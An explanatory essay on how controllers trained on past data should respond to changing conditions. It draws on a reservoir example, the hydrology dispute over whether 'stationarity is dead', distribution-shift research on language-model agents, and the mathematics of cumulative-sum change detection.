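# How AI controllers trained on past data should act when conditions change

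## Controllers, past data and changing conditions

A controller is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Examples include a thermostat, software that times traffic lights from a count of waiting cars, and a program that decides each spring how much water a reservoir will deliver to farms. A controller's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or they can use a learning algorithm to search past records for the rule that would have done best on them. A learned policy can work very well as long as conditions stay like those in the records. How the controller should act when conditions change is a problem for water engineers and statisticians as much as for AI researchers.

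Developers usually judge a learned policy by its score on past data. This relies on what *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the "closed-world assumption", that the data a system encounters in operation come from the same distribution as its training and test data. Testing on held-out records, the standard precaution, does not help, because those records come from the same past. Theorists have looked for guarantees that still hold when conditions change. As *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains, the bounds they seek limit the error in new conditions to the error in the old ones plus a measure of how far the two differ. Training provides only the first term, and if the second is large, the bound permits almost any error.

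Suppose a reservoir's yearly inflow has a mean of 100 units of water and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two years in three bring between 80 and 120. Once a year, a controller commits to delivering a quantity of water. The reservoir is too small to carry much water from one year to the next, so committing more than the year's inflow leads to a shortfall. The controller has learned from past records to commit 80 units. If inflows follow a bell curve, this causes a shortfall in about 16 years out of 100. Later the mean falls to 90 while the standard deviation stays at 20, and the same commitment causes a shortfall in about 31 years out of 100. The earlier failure rate was correct for the old conditions but no longer applies, and the change is hard to detect from yearly inflow measurements because the drop of 10 units is only half the standard deviation.

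### Stationary processes

"The river has changed" can mean two things, and the difference matters a good deal to what a controller should do. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, go back to the definition that the mathematicians Khinchin and Kolmogorov gave in the 1930s. A random process is stationary if its joint probabilities do not depend on the date. For any dates t₁, …, tₙ, any levels a₁, …, aₙ and any delay τ,

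P(x(t₁) ≤ a₁, …, x(tₙ) ≤ aₙ) = P(x(t₁+τ) ≤ a₁, …, x(tₙ+τ) ≤ aₙ).

A wet year followed by two dry ones is then as probable from 2050 as it was from 1950. The process is nonstationary if the two sides differ for some choice of dates, levels and delay. Because the definition uses joint probabilities, the process is also nonstationary if single years keep their old probabilities but dry years start to arrive in runs, a change that would affect the reservoir's customers. A regime is a period in which the process that produces the observations keeps the same statistics. The reservoir has two, one with a mean of 100 and one with a mean of 90.

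The definition of stationarity concerns probabilities, which can stay the same while observed values change a lot. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari split a process into a steady random part and a shifting level. The process is nonstationary if the level follows a known function of time, but stationary if the level varies randomly under probabilities that never change, however large the variation looks. They plot an artificial series, generated by a stationary process, whose first 150 values contain a large jump at step 70 and a smaller drop at step 120. Most analysts would divide it into three regimes and call it nonstationary. In their view, a process should be called nonstationary only if someone can predict its change deterministically. A modeller who mistakes random variation for a trend treats it as explained, and will therefore understate the risk. Other water engineers reject this rule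 as too strict, some of them under the slogan "stationarity is dead".

The levels of real rivers do drift like this. Koutsoyiannis's *Hydrological Persistence and the Hurst Phenomenon* examines 663 yearly minimum levels of the Nile, measured near Cairo from 622 to 1284. The years 700 to 800 alone show a falling trend and the years 1000 to 1100 a rising one, but against the whole record both look like parts of larger random swings. These swings occur because wet years cluster with wet years and dry with dry, over decades. In such a process, the standard deviation of a k-year total is k^H times that of a single year, where H is 0.5 if the years are independent and about 0.85 for the Nile.

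For the reservoir in its first regime, the formula gives a 25-year average a standard deviation of 4 if the years are independent, and an average of 90 or less turns up about once in 160 such periods. With the Nile's H, the standard deviation is about 12, and the same average turns up about once in five periods. A controller that has just seen 25 years around 90 may therefore be facing either a new regime or a long dry spell in the old one. The running example stipulates that the mean has fallen, but the controller has only the gauge readings to judge by.

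### What can change

A shift is a difference between the conditions a controller trained on and those it now acts in. Suppose the reservoir controller measures the mountain snow in March (the input, x) and predicts the year's inflow (the outcome, y).

Winters may bring less snow while a given depth of snow still melts into the same inflow. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) adopts the definition that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation from input to outcome stays the same. The mean inflow can fall to 90 in this way even though everything the controller learned about snow is still true. The controller's weakness is that its training data may include few winters with so little snow. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning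 and AI* (2025) gives the example of a learned traffic-signal controller, which has the same problem when traffic volumes move away from those in its training. More data from the new range can fix the problem.

In label shift, or prior probability shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. During an epidemic, for example, more of a clinic's patients are ill, but the ill ones have the usual symptoms. Suppose a diagnostic program correctly identifies 80% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. When one patient in ten is sick, it is right 93.5% of the time. When three in ten are sick, it is right 90.5% of the time, although neither the program nor the disease has changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that an alarm that monitors accuracy can therefore go off when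 only the mix of cases has changed. But a patient with a given symptom is now more likely to be sick, so a treatment threshold chosen before the epidemic may still need adjusting.

The most damaging kind is concept shift, a change in the relation between what the controller measures and what it predicts. For example, if springs grow warmer and dry soil soaks up the meltwater, a snow depth that used to yield 100 units might now yield 90. The learned rule is then wrong even in the range where the controller has the most experience, and training on more old data only fits it more closely to the outdated relation. Clinics saw a case of this during the coronavirus pandemic. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, new diagnosis codes changed how often codes appeared and how they related to each other, and prediction models trained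 on earlier codes got worse from 2020 onwards.

As that case shows, different kinds of shift often happen together. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists patient demographics, disease prevalence, workflow and testing protocols among the causes of shifts in medicine, and a hospital can change several of these in one year. For controllers that act, Hodge and colleagues make a related distinction between shifts in what the system senses, such as when a robot trained in daylight operates at night, and shifts in how the world responds to its actions, such as when tyres lose their grip.

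Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt change, gradual change (in which old and new conditions alternate for a while before the new ones take over), incremental change by small steps, and recurrent change, in which old conditions return. The possibility of recurrent change is a reason to keep old policies.

### Changes the controller causes

The reservoir's controller does not cause a dry climate, but controllers do cause some other changes. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for the case in which deploying a policy changes the environment, because people, institutions and other software adapt to it. (They use "non-stationarity" more loosely than Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would allow.) Standard training treats the probability of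 reaching situation s′ after action a in situation s, P(s′ | s, a), as fixed, but after deployment it also depends on the policy.

Suppose the reservoir has delivered its 80 units reliably for ten years, so farmers replace their annual crops with orchards, which a single year without water can kill. The inflow has the same distribution as before, but the controller's own reliability has made a shortfall far more damaging. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a more direct example from medicine, in which a hospital introduces a predictive algorithm, doctors change their practice in response, and the new patient data no longer resemble the data used to train the algorithm.

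Changes of this sort undermine the obvious remedy of retraining on fresh data. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who learn their trade from an AI system's annotations and confirm its suggestions, while the system learns from their confirmations. The radiologists then appear to agree with the system, but their confirmations add little independent evidence to each round of retraining. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that the harder a system exploits past regularities, the faster others adapt and destroy those regularities. The mechanism is plausible, but the radiology case is hypothetical and does not measure how fast or how large the effect is.

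### Agents built on language models

Some controllers now run on large language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into subtasks, acts through tools such as databases and web services, observes the results and revises its plan. Under this definition, people check the system much less often than it acts. Two further sources of shift affect such agents.

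The tools that a controller uses can change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied servers that offer tools to language models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Across the version histories of 515 servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%. The share of servers that worked in weekly remote tests fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. When the researchers imitated such changes in test tasks, GPT-5.4's performance dropped by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%.

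An agent can fail when a tool's interface changes, even if the tool still does the same job. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed only tool descriptions, parameter names and the list of available tools. Extra tools with overlapping descriptions caused most of the drop in performance for their main test model, Qwen3.5-9B. On tasks the model had solved before the change, 65 of its 67 new failures were invalid or incomplete calls that an automatic checker could catch.

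A model gets no such error message when its knowledge is out of date. Its training data end at some date, and unless it looks things up, it acts on the world as it was then. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page from the AI company Anthropic, lists a training cutoff of June 2026, a release on 1 September 2026 and a retirement no sooner than 1 September 2027, by which time the model's newest training data will be more than a year old. Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may not know of events after their cutoffs. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with cutoffs from 2022 to 2024 on facts such as who coaches a team. They found that standard measures of uncertainty separated expired facts from current ones hardly better than chance, while a probe they trained on the models' internal activations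 did much better. The models are old and small by present standards, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Deep uncertainty and two ways to be wrong

The parties could calculate which commitment to choose if they agreed that there was a 30% chance that the reservoir's mean had fallen to 90, but often they do not agree. Uncertainty is called deep when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the possible futures. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, extend the term to disagreement over how the system works and how to value the outcomes. They give the example of the Channel Tunnel, whose planners greatly overestimated its traffic; most of the forecasts left out low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators made in response to the tunnel. Marchau and colleagues recommend preparing for several futures,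 monitoring which one arrives and adapting, in place of "predict-then-act". They concede that their methods take effort, which is worthwhile mainly when the uncertainty is deep, the options are many and the system is complex.

When conditions change, a controller trained on past data has to notice the change, decide how far to limit its own actions, and know when to hand a decision to people. Noticing the change does not ensure that it will do the other two. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents on conversations resumed after a scheduled event. In 116 of 346 cases, the agent stated in its reasoning that the date had passed but still recommended the outdated plan.

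Caution also has drawbacks. If the mean has fallen to 90, the controller must cut its commitment from 80 to 70 to bring the failure rate back to 16 years in 100. If the mean is still 100, the same cut withholds an eighth of the farmers' water every year to reduce the failure rate to about 7 in 100, which is lower than anyone asked for. Handing the decision to people takes time, and they may know no more about the river than the controller does. Caution is easier to justify where a mistake is irreversible, as with the orchards. Syed and colleagues likewise reserve their highest risk tier for uses in which failure does irreversible harm.

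Several kinds of evidence bear on how to strike this balance, and each has different weaknesses. Long river records show how much a natural process can vary, but rarely settle whether it has changed. Mathematical results give exact guarantees, but under assumptions that may no longer hold when conditions change. Planning studies show how agencies compare options when they have no agreed probabilities, though decades may pass before anyone can check the choice. In a simulation, the experimenter knows when the shift occurs and can score every response to it, but the conditions are only as unusual as the designer made them. Experiments on trained AI agents test a real controller instead of a simplified one, usually in an artificial environment. Records of deployed systems come from conditions that nobody designed, but they seldom show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently.

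## What past records can show: the dispute over stationarity in water engineering

Engineers who design dams and levees rely on past data much as a learned controller does. They use old gauge readings to estimate how often each flow occurs, then size the structure so that it will fail no more often than its owners accept. The method works if those frequencies stay the same for the fifty years or more that the structure will stand, a condition called stationarity. In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that "stationarity is dead" and that planners should stop assuming it by default. Other hydrologists objected, which led to a long argument about how much engineers can learn from records of past flows.

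Engineers had long corrected their records for dams, drainage works and growing cities. They did not correct for changes in climate, because these seemed small compared with natural variation and the safety margins already kept to allow for short records. Milly's group argued that warming had made ignoring changes in climate unsafe. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which changes where and how hard rain falls, and shrinking snowpacks store less water for the summer. The worldwide pattern of streamflow trends matched climate models and was unlikely to have come from natural variation alone. The models also projected that runoff would leave its historical range within the lifetime of projects then starting. The evidence for floods was weaker, since searches for a recent change in their worldwide frequency had been inconclusive.

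Milly's group wanted to replace fixed probabilities with ones that change over time, estimated from gauge records, traces of earlier floods and droughts, and the combined results of several climate models. They knew this would be hard. As Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) later explained in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, engineers can check their corrections for a new dam or suburb against other river basins, but they have no other planet against which to check a correction for warming.

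### Long memory and apparent trends

Hydrologists call the Nile's kind of clustering long-term persistence, and it makes trends hard to recognise. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, pointed out that a stationary process with a long memory can produce a record that looks nonstationary. Hydrologists had known this for more than forty years, he wrote, but had not brought it fully into the discussion. He added that nobody can be sure an apparent trend is real, however long it has lasted. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, ran trend tests on artificial series with long-term persistence and found that tests that ignore the persistence greatly overstate the significance of trends.

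Long-term memory in a river's flow can make a real fall much harder to detect. Suppose an analyst knows that the reservoir's old mean inflow was 100 and sets an alarm threshold that the average of the last 25 years would fall below only 5% of the time if the mean had not changed. If the years are independent, the threshold is 93.4, and the analyst misses a real fall to 90 about 20% of the time. If the inflows have the same memory as the Nile's, that threshold gives a false alarm about 30% of the time. Lowering it to about 80 brings false alarms back to 5%, but the analyst then misses the fall to 90 about 80% of the time. Averaging over more years hardly helps in this case. To catch the fall half the time with false alarms held at 5%, the analyst needs about 2,800 years of data, compared with 11 if the years are independent.

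Lins and Cohn (2011) concluded in *Stationarity* that humility may matter more than physics in such circumstances. They suggested that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose match to reality is uncertain.

### The need for a known cause

Another objection rests on the rule that only a predictable change counts as nonstationary. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, defend the rule by pointing out that the mean of a random process at a given date is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it. A modeller who cannot write down how that number changes with time therefore has no nonstationary model to use, and a mean that varies at random only widens the spread. Suppose the reservoir's mean inflow is redrawn every year from a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the usual yearly variation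 around that mean has a standard deviation of 20. The inflow then has a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4, in every year, and the process is stationary.

The critics would have engineers deal with ignorance about the future in the same way. An engineer who suspects that the mean may change but doesn't know in which direction should keep the stationary model and widen its spread. To hold the shortfall rate at 16 years in 100, the engineer would then commit about 78 units from the reservoir instead of 80.

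The critics accept nonstationary models in some cases. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari require the modeller to deduce the function of time from causes, then check it against data not used to build the model. Urban growth can meet both requirements, because records of how much of a river basin people have paved over help explain why its floods have grown. Even then, they would rather convert the old record to present conditions, for example by recalculating past flows as if a recent dam had always stood, and treat the future as stationary. They reserve nonstationary models of the future for changes that people plan and control, such as a new dam.

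A stationary model with memory can still respond to recent conditions. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would use the recent average and a reduced variance for a near-term forecast, and the long-run average and the full variance for a distant one. After 25 dry years, such a model predicts a low inflow next year, much as a model with a new, lower mean would. The dispute therefore matters less for a controller that chooses its commitment one year at a time than for an engineer who must fix the height of a dam for fifty years.

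Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested the demand for a known cause on three published nonstationary analyses: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals to the original estimates and checked how much the results depended on the choice of model. An analyst who uses a nonstationary model to design a structure assumes that the fitted pattern of change will continue for the structure's whole life. If the analyst infers that pattern from the data alone, without a well-defined mechanism, the choice of pattern adds uncertainty. Serinaldi and Kilsby found that such models may predict extreme floods no better than stationary ones, and that a wrong choice of pattern can easily give physically inconsistent results.

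### Bias, variance and tests of prediction

The objection that is easiest to quantify is that extra parameters can increase a model's error. A stationary model of a changing river is biased, meaning its estimates are wrong on average. A model with a trend can remove the bias, but it has to estimate more quantities from the same few data, so its estimates vary more from one possible record to another. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus this variance. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis argue that engineers should compare this total for the two models before choosing one. They add that if the trend comes from an unreliable climate projection, both the bias and the variance may increase.

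For a straight-line trend in independent years, the comparison has a simple answer. Fitting the trend reduces the error only if the true slope is larger than the standard error with which the record can measure it, which is

σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single year and n the number of years. With 30 years of data from the reservoir, this comes to 0.42 units a year. A decline of 10 units over those 30 years is only a third of a unit a year. An analyst with nothing but the record would therefore do better, on average, to ignore a decline that is real. If the analyst extends the fitted line 25 years past the end of the record, the prediction of the mean has a standard error of 17 units, against less than 4 for the plain average. With 100 years of data the break-even slope falls to 0.07 units a year, and fitting the trend becomes worthwhile much sooner.

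Yu, Cohn and Stedinger (2015), in *Estimating Non-stationary Flood Risk in a Changing Climate*, made the comparison for the 100-year flood, the flow that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. They used simulated and resampled flood records with trends, and projected the flood 25 and 50 years ahead by five methods:

- the standard stationary method in US national guidelines
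- a model with a trend whose slope the analyst already knows
- a model with a trend estimated from the flood record
- a stationary model fitted only to the last 30 years
- the stationary estimate plus a safety factor, such as 25%

The model with the known slope had the smallest error. Most of the gain came from knowing the slope, but in practice an analyst is unlikely to know it, because a flood record by itself seldom provides it. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating the slope from the record, instead of using the stationary method, only if floods are changing by at least 0.5% a year. The stationary method, the 30-year window and the safety factor were all often inaccurate, so the results don't support the old practice either.

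Simulations depend on the trends their designers put in. *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (Luke, Vrugt and colleagues, 2017) instead used 1,250 real US records of yearly flood peaks, fitting models to one part of each record and testing their predictions on the rest. Nonstationary models can describe past floods better than stationary ones, but a flood manager needs a model that predicts floods outside the data used to fit it. Luke and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports "updated stationarity", in which an analyst uses any past trend to estimate flood probabilities at the end of the record, then assumes they will not change. For a learned controller, the equivalent is to retrain for present conditions without extrapolating the change.

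A cruder way to update is to throw away the record from before a sudden change. *Single Shift Segmentation* tried this on 84 US gauges with more than a century of data each, 66 of them on rivers that people had substantially altered.

*Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* reports that splitting a record where a statistical test found a significant change point, and fitting each part separately, improved flood estimates in some regions and at some types of site.

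### What the two sides agree on

Part of the quarrel is about which quantity the word "stationarity" describes. In their 2015 reply, Milly and colleagues write a river's flow as

Z(t) = a(t) + b(t)z(t),

where a(t) and b(t) are fixed functions of time, which greenhouse gas emissions might determine, and z(t) is random variation whose probabilities never change. If a or b changes, Z is nonstationary even though z is stationary. Matalas had objected that to call flows nonstationary is to suggest that they have no stationary random part, and Montanari and Koutsoyiannis that every model needs such a part. Milly and colleagues agree that it does. They had declared the stationarity of Z dead, they explain, and their critics were defending that of z.

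The critics advise keeping a stationary model and widening its spread, but the two sides can also disagree about whether the widened model is still stationary. An engineer who uses a standard deviation of 20 for the reservoir's past and 22.4 for its future has let the probabilities depend on the date. Milly and colleagues point out that this is nonstationary by the definition both sides use. The critics could answer that the wider spread applied to the past too, and that a short record had hidden it.

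Each side concedes much to the other. Milly and colleagues accept that extra parameters add variance, that persistence can look like a trend, and that the flow record alone is unlikely to reveal the effect of warming. They treat climate projections as samples of possible futures, subject to error, and say that nobody has yet found a suitable replacement for stationarity. The critics accept nonstationary models where a known cause drives the change, and Lins and Cohn grant that human influence on the climate may call for wider margins of uncertainty. Both sides want long, unbroken gauge records and models that combine physics with statistics.

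The two sides still disagree about what to do when physics points to a change without giving its size or shape. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis hold that modellers must then use a stationary model, because they have no function of time to put in its place. Milly and colleagues answer that the effects of warming are growing, so engineers can't assume they will stay negligible over the life of a dam, even if they don't show in the record today. The critics have the better case against drawing a precise trend line through a short record. But not knowing the shape of a change doesn't show that the old probabilities still hold, and a wider spread may be too small a correction. The wider spread lowers the reservoir's commitment to 78 units, but if the mean falls to 90, the commitment needs to fall to 70.

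### False alarms and missed trends

Hydrologists usually test for a trend by assuming that there is none and calculating how often chance would produce a slope as steep as the one they observe. If that probability is below 5%, they report a trend. This fixes the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed trends, and Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, complain that published trend studies give little or no attention to missed trends. A missed trend leaves flood defences too weak, and Vogel and colleagues consider the resulting damage often much more costly than the unneeded defences built after a false alarm.

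For a straight-line trend, they give the probability β of missing it as

β = P(T ≤ t* − δ√n), with δ = ρ/√(1 − ρ²).

n is the number of years, and ρ is the correlation between flow and time. T follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is close to a bell curve. t* is the value T exceeds with probability equal to the chosen false-alarm rate.

If the correlation is 0.3, δ is 0.314. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 30 years of data, t* is 1.70 and δ√n is 1.72, so the test misses the trend whenever T is below −0.02, which happens 49% of the time. With 100 years of data and the same false-alarm rate, t* is 1.66 and δ√n is 3.14, and the test misses the trend 7% of the time.

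These figures describe a strong trend. At the reservoir, a correlation of that size means a change of about 22 units over the length of the record. If the mean declined steadily by only 10 units over 30 years, the correlation would be about 0.14 in magnitude, and the test would miss the decline 81% of the time. The formula also assumes that years are independent, so long-term persistence makes the test less reliable. It applies to a single test on a fixed record, whereas an alarm that runs continuously can err at every reading and needs different mathematics.

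Vogel and colleagues think analysts can reduce both kinds of error at once only by waiting for more data or by explaining the flows better, which raises the correlation. The explanatory variable can be the concentration of carbon dioxide or the area of paved ground instead of time, so a known cause helps an analyst detect a change as well as justify a model of it. Vogel and colleagues also suggest reversing the test, so that analysts presume a trend until the data contradict it and the 5% limit applies to missed trends.

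The choice between the two errors depends on what each would cost. *A risk-based approach to flood management decisions in a nonstationary world* (Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen, 2014) combines the results of a trend test with the cost of building defences and the damage those defences would avoid. It compares options by expected regret. The regret of a decision is how much more it costs than the best decision for the conditions that actually occur. Expected regret is the average regret over the possible conditions, weighted by their probabilities.

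Cutting the reservoir's commitment can be the better choice even when a test finds no trend, as an invented example shows. Suppose the parties start with even odds that inflows have a downward trend with a correlation of 0.3 in size. Keeping the old commitment has a regret of 4 if the trend is real, and cutting it has a regret of 1 if there is no trend. A test on 30 years of data finds no trend, but because the test misses half of such trends, the probability of one falls only from 50% to 34%. Cutting is then better, with an expected regret of 0.66 against 1.36 for keeping the commitment. If 100 years of data show no trend, the probability falls to 7%, and keeping the commitment is better, at 0.28 against 0.93. The weakness of this calculation is that it starts from even odds, and under deep uncertainty the parties do not agree on any starting probability.

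### Adaptive designs and current standards

Brown (2010), in *The End of Reliability*, accepted that stationarity was dead and asked what that meant for design. Engineers traditionally build to a fixed reliability, the probability that a system does not fail. A levee built for the 100-year flood is 99% reliable in any year if the estimate of that flood is right. Brown doubted that better models would soon make such estimates dependable. Projections from global climate models differ and are too coarse for a single river basin, and the techniques that translate them to a smaller scale rely on their own stationarity assumptions.

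Brown proposed a thought experiment: design a water system with no flow records at all. He would rely on forecasts, let the operating rules change with them, and assume that the design value will eventually prove wrong. The system should therefore limit the damage when a flood or drought exceeds that value. It should also keep rarely needed measures in reserve, such as temporary transfers of water between users or land set aside for controlled flooding. Such a system would help whether or not the river is stationary, because flow can vary widely even on a stationary river. Brown admitted that the ideas had only anecdotal support and that operators need a back-up plan for when a forecast is wrong. He later helped to develop decision scaling, a planning method that begins with the conditions under which a system would fail.

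Some structures are hard to adapt. Galloway, Link and Baecher, writing in *Civil Engineering* in 2024, note that raising a levee also means widening its base. They favour the approach of the Dutch Delta Programme, which plans flood defences in stages and builds each stage as conditions require. They write that the United States still uses the fixed standard. When engineers redesigned the defences of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, they analysed a wide range of storms, but Congress directed them to use the 100-year flood as the basic criterion. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, 68% of the homes that flooded in Harris County, Texas, lay outside the mapped 100-year floodplain. Many of the flooded areas were away from rivers and coasts, and the maps had never identified them as at risk, so the figure does not show that the climate had changed.

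Official guidance has begun to address nonstationarity. The U.S. Code's *Title 15, §8562* requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to consider nonstationarity whenever it updates its estimates of probable maximum precipitation, which engineers use for high-risk structures such as large dams. In Britain, the Environment Agency published Faulkner, Griffin and colleagues' *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* (2020).

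The larger change concerns ordinary storms. US engineers size drains and culverts using NOAA's Atlas 14, a set of rainfall estimates that assumes stationarity. Its replacement, Atlas 15, will assume that the probabilities of extreme rain change over time. The first of its two planned volumes estimates present-day probabilities after allowing for trends in the historical record, which is close to updated stationarity. The second uses adjustment factors from climate models to project those probabilities as far as 2100, which is closer to what Milly's group proposed in 2008.

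The second volume's future has been uncertain. In July 2025, the *Daily Herald*'s *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall* reported that the Commerce Department had suspended work on it. *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, then announced that NOAA had confirmed that both volumes would go ahead. But slides by Smith (2025), of NOAA, describe a full release with only one volume, based on historical data. In its May *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), NOAA expected preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states by September 2026, about nine months later than it had planned the previous summer. NOAA was also finishing another volume of Atlas 14, for six eastern states and the District of Columbia. Atlas 14 remains the national standard until the final version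 of Atlas 15 replaces it.

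## Mathematical results on detecting a change

A controller needs a test it can run after every observation. Repeating a trend test works badly because, with a 5% false-alarm rate and fresh data each year, it raises a false alarm about every 20 years. Statisticians therefore judge continuous tests by the average time between false alarms and by the detection delay, the time between a shift and the alarm for it. Making a test more sensitive shortens both. Designers usually decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm, then look for the test with the shortest delay.

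### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest continuous test uses only the latest observation. At the reservoir, a test that raises an alarm for any inflow below 53.5 units would give a false alarm about once a century while the mean is 100. It would take less than three years on average to detect a fall in the mean to 60, but about 30 years to detect a fall to 90, because it makes no use of years that are only a little dry. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, that such tests catch large, abrupt shifts but discard the evidence in recent history.

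The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It needs the probability density of an observation in the old regime, f₀, and in the new one, f₁. After each observation xₙ, the controller updates a score:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))), starting from W₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b. (In the language of adaptive planning, b is a trigger.) The logarithm is positive if the observation is more probable in the new regime and negative if it is more probable in the old one. For a fall in mean inflow from 100 to 90, with a standard deviation of 20, it works out as (95 − xₙ)/40. The controller therefore does the following each year:

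1. Subtract the year's inflow from 95, the point halfway between the two means.
2. Divide the result by 40 and add it to the score.
3. If the score is now negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the score has reached b.

If the score starts at zero and the next five inflows are 105, 80, 90, 70 and 100, the score goes to 0, 0.375, 0.5, 1.125 and 1.0. An average year subtracts 0.125 in the old regime, so the score keeps returning to zero, but adds 0.125 in the new regime, so the score climbs. Without the reset in step 3, a long run of wet years would produce a large negative score, which later dry years would have to cancel before the alarm could go off. The reset also helps to date the shift, because Bourazas estimates that it began at the first observation after the score was last zero. This gives the operator a rough idea of which data to use for retraining.

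### How long detection takes

The average amount that an observation adds to the score after the shift measures how much information each observation gives about the change. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. For two bell curves with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ,

D = (μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2σ²).

A fall from 100 to 90 gives 0.125 units of information a year, and a fall from 100 to 60 gives 2.

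Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how short the delay can be. He judged a test by its average delay in the worst case, in which the shift comes at the worst moment and follows the least helpful run of earlier observations. If γ is the average time between false alarms, then for large γ the shortest possible delay is about

log γ / D,

and Lorden proved that Page's test achieves it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that the statistician T. L. Lai later proved the same limit for a less pessimistic measure of delay. Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986. As Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, recall, he showed that by Lorden's measure no test beats Page's at any false-alarm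 rate, frequent or rare.

With one false alarm per century at the reservoir, log γ is about 4.6. The formula gives a delay of about 37 years for a fall to 90 and just over two years for a fall to 60. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add 18 years to the delay for the small fall, but only about one year for the large one.

The figure of 37 years is too long, because one false alarm per century is not rare enough for the formula to be accurate. Bourazas gives a closer approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund:

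γ ≈ (exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1)/(2k²).

Here k is half the shift that the test is looking for and h is the threshold, both in standard deviations. Replacing k with k minus the actual shift in the same expression gives the delay. For a fall to 90, k is 0.25, and an h of 4.42 gives one false alarm per century and a delay of about 15 years. For a fall to 60, the delay is still about two years. *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999), a manual for statistical software, tabulates run lengths computed by another method, and they agree with this expression. With k at 0.25 and h at 4, false alarms come 77 observations apart and the delay is 13.3 observations.

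The formula overestimates the delay because it assumes a threshold b of log γ, or 4.6, when 2.2 would be enough. With the higher threshold, the reservoir's false alarms would come about 1,400 years apart. As γ grows, the gap between the formula and the actual delay levels off at about 25 years, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the delay. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) found a similar constant gap in autocorrelated data.

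Even if detection takes only 15 years, a controller that keeps committing 80 units until then will cause about two more shortfalls than it would have under the old mean, and a single shortfall could kill an orchard. Detection is slow mainly because the river yields only one observation a year. A traffic controller that took a reading every minute could detect a shift of the same relative size in about 80 minutes, with one false alarm a year, if the readings were independent.

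### Where the assumptions fail

Page's test assumes that the designer knows the old regime exactly. An operator with 25 independent years of records can estimate the reservoir's mean only with a standard error of 4 units. If the true mean was 96 and the operator took it to be 100, false alarms would come about every 38 years instead of every 100 years.

The designer also has to choose which shift to look for. A test tuned to a fall to 60 would take about 22 years to detect a fall to 90, compared with 15 for a test tuned to the smaller fall. Tuning for a fall to 90 when the mean actually falls to 60 delays detection by only about a year, so tuning for the smallest shift that matters is safer. An alarm also does not prove that the mean has moved. Bourazas shows that doubling the standard deviation, with the mean unchanged, cuts the average time to an alarm from 200 observations to about 15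 in a typical test.

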